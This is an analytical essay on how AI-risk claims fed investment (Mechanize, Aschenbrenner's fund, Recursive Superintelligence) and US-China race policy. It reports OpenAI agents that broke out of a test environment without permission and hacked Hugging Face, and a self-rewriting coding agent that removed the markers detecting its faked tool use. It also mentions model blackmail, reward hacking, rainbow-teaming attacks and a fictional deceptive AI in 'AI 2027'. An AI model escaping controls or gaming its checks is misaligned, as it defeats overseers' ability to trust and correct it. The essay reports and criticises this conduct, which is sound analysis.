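Anyone who accepts the power claim, that AI will do most of the world's work, has a reason to invest in the companies that build it, whether they think the danger is real or, like the investor Marc Andreessen, imaginary. Since 2024, several people who used to forecast AI or study how to control it have raised money from investors who expect this. Some critics go further and suspect that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are advertisements.

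### From forecasting AI to automating all work

Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI, such as how much computing power companies use to train their models. Many people in the safety community relied on its figures, and some helped fund it. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, launched a startup called Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* quotes his announcement that Mechanize would "enable the full automation of all work".

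Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, such as an imitation of a programmer's job, where AI systems can practise by reinforcement learning. In its announcement, the company described its possible market as everyone's wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. The founders thought full automation might take 10 to 30 years. The company's backers include Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

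Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others suspected that Epoch's research had been helping AI companies' work on capabilities all along. Barnett replied that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and that Mechanize would make no meaningful use of Epoch's data or benchmarks. A defender added that Barnett had publicly argued against a slowdown for years. Several people who disliked the startup accepted that he had not betrayed the cause, because he had never joined it. But one of them thought Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had probably helped him see that he could profit from a company. That seems likely, and his promise about Epoch's data and benchmarks could not prevent him from benefiting from what he knew.

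In an essay called "The future of AI is already written", the founders also argued that somebody will inevitably build AI that replaces workers, so choosing to build only tools that assist them is a "false choice". Drago, a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, answered that people can decide which technologies to develop first. The founders' essay also fits awkwardly with their own ambitions. They told the New York Times that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", so they must think they can at least affect when it arrives.

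### Mechanize's case against the danger claim

Many founders who reject the claim that AI is dangerous do so in a sentence or two. But Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply at length to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to evolution. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, and humans ended up loving ice cream, which nobody could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training will likewise leave a powerful AI with strange aims that its builders never chose.

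Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing a person learns in life. AI training uses gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's parameters directly, so they compare it with a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

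This weakens the analogy with evolution. But children are born with human brains, which are already inclined to pick up the morals of the people around them, and an AI system may have no such inclination. Gradient descent also responds only to what a system does in training, so if two systems have different aims but give the same answers there, their builders can't tell from the scores which one has the aims they wanted.

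Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI misbehaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and the other two founders point out that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail and antisemitism are human faults, so these cases are poor evidence of alien drives. Their objection to the word "alien" is a good one, but it isn't very comforting, because humans with a great deal of power have done terrible things. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that AI systems seek power, which plenty of humans do.

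Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that nothing would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its aims, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since the coworker might conceivably be planning to poison everyone.

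With the colleague, however, we already know how rarely people poison each other at work. Suppose that a truly friendly AI and one with hidden aims would each give friendly answers 99 percent of the time. A friendly answer is then no evidence either way, and we are left with whatever we believed beforehand. Friendly answers therefore can't settle the disagreement between Barnett and colleagues, who start from the view that hidden malice is implausible without specific evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who start from the view that most possible aims would be bad for people.

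Finally, the founders expect engineers to make AI safe as they did cars and planes, by releasing versions, noticing faults and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares say this won't work, because the first AI able to kill everyone must already be safe. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They say AI systems will spend time in that middle range, where people can see what goes wrong.

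One such warning came in 2026. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together, without permission, to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. They also sent each other tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing, which people could read afterwards. The founders had been right that there would be warnings, but a warning is useful only if the companies take the time to act on it. In the same essay, the founders accept that reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task, is a real risk. Mechanize sells the kind of training environment in which reward hacking happens.

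People who had followed Barnett's writing said he held similar views well before Mechanize existed, which suggests that the founders did not simply invent these arguments to justify the company. Barnett had, however, once sketched his own "modal tale of AI doom", which began with people using AI to automate their work. The founders have openly rejected the claim of danger and given reasons, which is more than most of the companies' critics expect of them.

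### "Situational Awareness", the essay and the fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, a charge he disputes. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay in which he argued that AI could match the best AI researchers by 2027 and then speed up its own development. Many people in government read it.

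The essay has a chapter on safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence reliably, and that during an intelligence explosion "failure could easily be catastrophic". But he thought the problem was solvable. He wanted companies to set aside a large part of their computing power for alignment, with AI systems doing much of the research. He also wanted the United States to be far enough ahead that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety at the critical time. So he accepted that AI was dangerous, but the only restraint he supported was a possible delay near the end.

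That September he started a hedge fund of the same name. According to TIKR, an investment research company, the fund began with about $225 million from Patrick Collison, his brother John and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. It had more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*.

The fund invested in what the essay said AI would need. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes the fund's bets on electricity suppliers and bitcoin miners. Miners already have large buildings and power connections, which they can use for AI chips. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) goes through a filing from last May, when the fund also held put options, which gain value when share prices fall, on $8.46 billion of shares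 in the big AI chip companies. The fund's largest private investment was in Anthropic.

Investors came to use the name "Leopold trade" for buying shares in companies that supply data centres and betting against software companies that AI might replace. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's judgement that much of what Aschenbrenner's essay predicted had come true, including enormous spending on infrastructure and trouble for traditional software firms.

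Aschenbrenner's fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). A fund that borrows three dollars for every dollar of its own holds four dollars of shares, so if the shares fall by 17 percent, it loses about two-thirds of its own money. When AI shares fell that month, the banks asked for more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell most of his public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. The fund lost 67 percent in July and had about $10 billion left.

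Roytburg puts the fund's earlier size at $45 billion, while Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, puts it at $24 billion. A fund that loses 67 percent and ends with $10 billion must have begun with about $30 billion, so the figures probably measure different things or refer to different dates.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts became bolder after the loss. In a letter to investors of 24 November, he predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2028. Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) adds that he expects AI to advance as much in 2027 as in the previous three years, and the leading AI companies' combined revenue to pass $1 trillion a year by the end of that year. He also promised more caution, but about money. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) quotes his pledge not to risk the fund's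 survival: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

None of the fund's known purchases pays for the safety programme in the essay, except perhaps the stake in Anthropic, which does some of that research. More importantly, the fund does well when companies build data centres quickly, so a successful slowdown would cost its investors money. Aschenbrenner may still believe what he wrote in his chapter on safety. He had never asked anyone to stop the race, and an investor can think a race is dangerous while expecting it to continue.

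The fund's effect on AI is also easy to exaggerate. When it buys existing shares in a memory-chip maker, the money goes to whoever sold them. The company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. By contrast, a private startup that sells new shares gets the cash and can spend it on chips. The fund's early backers were already enthusiastic technology investors, who would probably have put the money into AI anyway.

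### Selling the intelligence explosion

In January 2026, Richard Socher, who ran the search company You.com, was raising money for a startup that would have AI improve itself, the process that I. J. Good had expected to cause an intelligence explosion. "AI is code, and AI can code," Socher said at a conference, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). He argued that if people had AI improve its own code in the right way, they could automate the scientific method.

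The startup Recursive Superintelligence announced itself in May with $650 million from investors who valued it at $4.65 billion. They included GV, Google's venture capital arm, and the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) notes that it had fewer than 30 employees and no product, so the investors were paying for the people and the idea.

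Recursive's founders called recursive self-improvement "the fastest path to superintelligence" in an announcement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In July the company agreed to spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud computing over several years. In Amazon's press release (2026), Socher said that "as our research loops run autonomously, that advantage will compound".

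AI companies had named this loop as a hazard. In its 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned that a system improving itself could produce a burst of progress too fast for people "to anticipate and react". Transformer also cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to 20 times as fast. At 20 times the speed, a year's progress would take about 18 days, less time than many companies need to test a new model.

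Recursive's backers have said much less about control than about speed. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes a system that will find its own weaknesses, write its own tests and rewrite its own code. The first goal is for it to match the ability of "50,000 PhDs" working on AI. On safety, GV says that the system will run experiments to "safely" improve itself, and that the founders are humble, are committed to safety and pioneered a method called rainbow teaming.

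In an interview summarised by AIChief, Socher explained rainbow teaming, a technique in which one AI tries to make another say harmful things, such as how to build a bomb. It tries many angles over millions of rounds, and the second AI then learns to resist. This is quicker than paying people to do it, and it should make a chatbot harder to misuse. But it depends on a person or program being able to recognise bad answers. A system that redesigns itself raises other problems, such as whether its successor still has the intended aims, and whether anyone can trust tests that the system wrote.

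Some of Recursive's staff have seen a small version of this. Co-founder Jeff Clune and four employees had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 experiment in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own program. The agent's score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. In one test, the researchers asked it to stop pretending that it had used tools when it hadn't. It removed the markers they used to detect the pretence, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem. To their credit, the researchers caught this and reported it openly. The system was also fairly weak, and they could still read its changes.

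There is little sign that Recursive's founders took their idea from the safety community. Clune had long worked on algorithms inspired by evolution, and Tim Rocktäschel, another founder, cites the novelist Stanisław Lem on the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. The founders worked on rainbow teaming, so they certainly know of the danger, but they seem to treat it as one engineering task among several.

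### What investors see in METR's chart

METR, the evaluator that Beth Barnes runs, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time how long skilled people take to do them. An AI model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI models would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in three doublings, or 21 months.

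METR made these measurements to give people some warning before AI became dangerous. But a rising line also appeals to investors. Sequoia Capital, one of the largest venture capital firms, used the chart in a January 2026 essay called "2026: This is AGI". The firm's partners extended the line and projected that AI agents could do an expert's full day of work by 2028 and a century of work by 2037. They urged founders to build companies on these agents.

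The chart doesn't show everything a customer needs to know. A model that succeeds half the time on day-long tasks also fails half the time, so someone has to check which results are right. The tasks are also tidier than most office work. METR's researchers discussed these limits, but the investors' essay kept the trend and left out most of the qualifications. METR can't control whether readers take its findings as a warning or as a sales forecast.

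### Are the warnings advertisements?

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. His targets were mainly academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts about their technology and then worried about the consequences. If a critic says that an app can control people's minds, for example, the app's makers may be pleased, because they have been telling advertisers the same thing.

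AI companies often give the warnings themselves. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists the usual explanations: that AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help your business, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism, and that if AI is so dangerous, governments may trust only a few large companies with it and shut out their competitors.

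In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would suit it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), in which he called some of what happens inside AI systems "inherently very scary".

OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 gives the critics some support. In February 2019 the company held back the full version, saying that it might be too easy to misuse, and the decision brought OpenAI worldwide attention. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) says that people should take AI companies' latest warnings seriously, but calls the companies "flawed messengers" whom one can reasonably accuse of marketing or of shifting blame. The column discloses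 that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.

Alexander says that the plots are "clearly false". One of his arguments is that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried, the opposite of what the marketing theory would predict.

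Alexander's list of independent voices wrongly includes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 but had joined the board of its nonprofit a month before Alexander wrote. Christiano's fears are much older than that appointment, so the error doesn't undermine Alexander's argument.

Alexander also shows that some executives were worried before they had anything to advertise. On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei discussed how to reduce the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. He didn't yet work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast he worried about an arms race and hoped that AI companies could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs, but OpenAI never formed one. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning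 to the same questions: "How do we raise more money? How do we win?"

This is strong evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, and it shows that he had heard the argument directly from Yudkowsky years before he pushed OpenAI to build GPT-3. But a sincere belief can still be good for business. A cigarette company that honestly believed its brand was the mildest would sell more cigarettes by saying so. Alexander's evidence is mostly about whether the executives mean what they say.

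### Danger, restraint and the price of a share

The claim that AI is dangerous should affect investors differently from the claim that its development should be restrained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar invested in an AI company has a 20 percent chance of becoming $10 and otherwise becomes nothing, so it is worth $2 on average. A dollar in an ordinary company reliably becomes $1.50. Now add a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Both investments are worthless in that case, so their average values fall to $1.80 and $1.35. The AI company is still the better investment, so someone who cares only about returns can believe there is a risk of extinction and choose it anyway.

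A ban, however, would hurt only the AI company. A 30 percent chance of a ban would cut its average value from $2 to $1.40, below that of the ordinary company. So a cynical executive would talk about AI's terrible power but avoid asking anyone to stop AI development. A request for a slowdown is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a warning about extinction.

Several executives made such requests in 2026. In the essay "We must pace the frontier", Amodei called for companies to coordinate to slow AI progress. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in "An Alien Mind" that he expected recursive self-improvement within a few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in a piece also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarises him as promising that OpenAI would hold back further scaling when necessary, alone if need be, and as saying that international coordination would also be needed.

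The companies still give up less by making these requests than they would by stopping. A slowdown that binds everybody lets the leading companies keep their lead and might save them a lot of money on chips. Anthropic also sold shares to the public that autumn, so its executives were warning about AI and seeking investors at about the same time. The promise to hold back "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when that is, much as its 2018 Charter did.

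Their statements soon caused them legal trouble. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. On 12 November, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta to block further development of the most advanced models, citing the leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Neither lawsuit shows what the executives believe, but if the warnings were meant as advertising, they carried a legal risk, which the companies may not have foreseen.

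The companies' lobbying reflects less well on them. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful AI models. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials to weaken the EU's AI law. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped fund a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

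OpenAI repeatedly lobbied to loosen rules on AI, which is hard to reconcile with either the theory that it wants strict rules to keep out competitors or Altman's 2015 promise to "aggressively support all regulation". The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's leaders did worry about AI, but not enough to accept rules that would hinder them. Anthropic's lobbying has been more consistent with what its executives say.

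The most convincing warnings come from people who have left AI companies, because they have given something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years spent training models there and at OpenAI, and probably gave up millions of dollars. His post about it received 159 million views. He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026) quotes his fear that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Dozens of politicians called for new rules that week. His resignation is very unlikely to have been planned as marketing. But his sincerity doesn't show that the colleagues who stayed are sincere, and they could have other reasons for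 what they say.

### What were the investors paying for?

The investors in these cases seem to have been paying for forecasts of how powerful AI would become. Mechanize found backers while its founders were denying the danger, and Recursive's backers mentioned safety only briefly. Aschenbrenner's essay contained a warning, but his fund made its money from what he had said about chips, memory and electricity. When AI shares fell in July 2026, traders were responding to worries that spending on data centres was not producing clear returns.

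Some investors dislike the warnings. In May, Fortune (2026) described an essay from Andreessen's firm that dismissed predictions of mass unemployment as unhelpful marketing and bad economics. The firm owns shares in many AI companies, so it would have little reason to complain if frightening people were good for those shares. It may be worried that frightened voters will demand laws, which matters less to an AI company's sales staff, who are thinking of customers.

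Warnings can still help to sell AI indirectly, because the speaker first has to argue that AI is or will become powerful, and the audience may remember only that part. This would happen whether the speaker was Amodei, who has a company to finance, or Yudkowsky, who wants the companies closed.

Fear of AI probably helped at least one company raise money. Jaan Tallinn had been donating to Yudkowsky's institute for a decade when he led Anthropic's first funding round. He feared AI, and Anthropic's founders were offering to build it more carefully than other people would. Investors who didn't share his fear joined in much larger numbers later, once there was a product to sell.

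## How did warnings about AI become arguments for a race between countries?

Investors who accepted the power claim put money into AI, and governments that accept it worry that another country will get there first. Writers on AI risk had given them grounds for that worry. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligent machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world, and he warned that projects racing to be first would neglect safety. American officials have since used the argument about strategic advantage as a reason to hurry, without the warning about safety.

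It is unclear how many US officials got the idea of an AI race from Bostrom or his readers. Some of the people behind Joe Biden's restrictions on computer chips had links to the AI safety community, and Vice President J. D. Vance says he read one of its best-known warnings. But companies were telling the US government about a race with China before most officials had heard of superintelligence, and the AI plans that Donald Trump's administration published in 2025 have no visible link to writing about AI risk.

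### The first sales pitches

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind their Chinese rivals. Defence contractors used the same argument, which didn't depend on AI becoming smarter than people, to ask for more military spending on AI.

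In 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Two years later, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

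### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Seven years later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended such a project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

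The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking, which would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part of this definition is roughly what most people mean by AGI, but the second describes a more capable system, close to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. The commission was therefore asking Congress to race to build the kind of system Bostrom had warned about, and its recommendation did not require that anyone be able to control it.

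Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time. Asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the United States had it than China, though there were "definitely risks along the way". This doesn't answer the concern, because if nobody can control AGI, it hardly matters which government funded it.

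It isn't clear what the commissioners had read. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea "hit the mainstream" with Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay in June 2024. The essay may have influenced the commission, which reported five months later, but the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison, and Kuiken also mentioned the Apollo programme.

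Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's full report is almost 800 pages long and contains no real evidence for this. It mentions AGI only a few times, when recommending that the United States build it.

Some people who took superintelligence just as seriously opposed a crash project. In March 2025 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a rival would probably respond with sabotage. *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) describes the system of deterrence they proposed instead, in which states sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. Two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper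 advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

### What Vance had read

In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nicholas Welch quotes Vance, then a senator, at a hearing in July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. Vance complained that the heads of large technology companies kept coming to Congress to talk about "terrible safety dangers" and ask for rules. He suspected that the rules would protect those companies from competitors.

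In February 2025 JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He expected AI to make workers more productive rather than replace them, so he was rejecting much of the claim that AI will be very powerful, as well as the caution. "AI 2027" did not come out until April, though his interest in that scenario is often mentioned together with the speech.

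Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander and three others. In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that take over more and more of its own research. In October 2027 its best model turns out to be deceiving its makers and planning to make its successor like itself. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to stop and check or carry on. In the "Race" ending they carry on and the machines replace humanity, while in the "Slowdown" ending they stop long enough to keep control.

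Vance discussed the scenario with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that Pethokoukis quotes. Vance said he had read the paper and was worried, mostly about computer security and attacks on communications. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China did not pause too, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

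Vance offered the fear of losing to China as a reason not to commit to a pause. The story had anticipated this argument, and in it the belief leads to extinction. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the passage in which the people in charge believe they must keep building or "they will catastrophically lose to China".

Vance's "I don't know" was an improvement on his position in Paris, because he at least treated a pause as something a government might do. Some readers nonetheless concluded that the scenario had failed completely with the official it most needed to persuade. Vance did not need the scenario to learn about the race. Welch shows that he was already judging almost every question of foreign policy, including Ukraine and the climate, by its effect on competition with China. He seems to have added a frightening new technology to a rivalry he already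 believed in.

Kokotajlo's team has since written a sequel, "AI 2040: Plan A". According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree in the scenario to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment.

### The White House's own plans

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. In its first line, the plan describes the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) summarises the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security.

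This sounds like the commission's race to AGI, but several of the officials around the plan did not believe in that goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, then the administration's chief adviser on AI, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. That is an ordinary commercial aim, which someone could hold without having read Bostrom. The plan also supported research into how AI systems work and how to control them, which was a small part of the safety community's programme, but it did not suggest slowing down.

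A more likely influence was Marc Andreessen, whose firm had employed Krishnan. In 2023 Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would use it to win global dominance. He borrowed the form of a warning about AI but presented a foreign government as the danger instead of the AI itself.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, also resembles the commission's proposal. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes a programme to speed up scientific research with AI and strengthen American leadership, and AGI is not its stated goal. There is no documented link to AI risk writing either, and comparisons to the Manhattan Project are too common in American politics to be evidence of one.

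By 2026 the administration had become somewhat more cautious. In the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump again rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but wrote that advanced AI introduced "new national security considerations". Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

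At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord was voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making it binding. Trump also ordered federal agencies to start calling AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

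No other government has adopted the risk writers' vocabulary so literally or removed so much of its meaning. Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a machine that did not yet exist and that people should prepare for with great care. The new name came with a safety agreement, though, so the official kept some of the caution along with the excitement. Audits may catch a dangerous model, but they fall well short of what the argument for restraint requires.

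### One policy on chips, two reasons for it

Training the strongest AI models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. In October 2022, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to these chips and to the equipment for making them.

The link to the safety community is much firmer here. Transformer reports that WIRED traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund the research group and is also Transformer's main funder. After ChatGPT came out, more of Biden's officials began to think that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that the first country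 to have it would dominate the rest.

Still, an official who once studied human extinction may have other reasons for restricting chips. In 2022 the government publicly justified the restrictions mainly by citing China's military, and many people with no interest in superintelligence supported them.

The competitive argument for export controls on chips is that China will have weaker AI if it has fewer chips. The safety argument is that a longer lead gives American companies time to test their models before anyone catches up. An agreement would also need fewer parties if only a few groups could build the most dangerous systems, and inspectors can track chips much more easily than ideas.

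The safety and competitive arguments lead to the same rule, so people who disagree about almost everything else can support it. But those who make the safety argument want the leader to use up some of its lead by going more slowly, which those who make the competitive argument would consider a waste. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up quickly, keep key chips from rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. The plan is partly an attempt to address his worries about both AI and China.

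The measures meant to keep the US ahead of China have lasted better than those meant to make AI safer. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers to report safety tests on their largest models. His administration kept many of the chip controls, though it loosened some. Nvidia called the controls "misguided", and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. This makes sense for someone who doesn't expect AGI soon, because there is less reason to give up chip sales if no country is about to gain a permanent lead.

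The US had tightened its chip controls again by late 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses access to rented chips entirely. The controls may well give American companies more time, but no federal law obliges them to use it for safety.

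### Did China take up the same ideas?

China's published policy does not look much like a race to AGI. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and is mostly about getting AI into ordinary industries. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise describes China's approach as quite different from the American preoccupation with AGI.

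Governments don't publish all their plans, so the Chinese government's silence about AGI is only weak evidence that it has no state project to build AGI. The lack of any concerted effort to pool the country's computing power is stronger evidence, because such a project would need that effort and it would be hard to hide.

Chinese AI companies are closer to the American pattern, in that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They have much less money for it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese companies may also mean something milder by AGI, because the usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Zhipu, however, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. It would be hard to show that these companies took up arguments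 about AI risk and left out the caution, since a Chinese founder could have wanted AGI because of OpenAI's success without encountering the warnings that preceded it.

### A model of the race

Three researchers at Bostrom's institute worked out how an AI race could go wrong well before any government proposed one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The teams could equally be companies or countries.

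- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.
- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

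If *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and teams gain little from cutting corners. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

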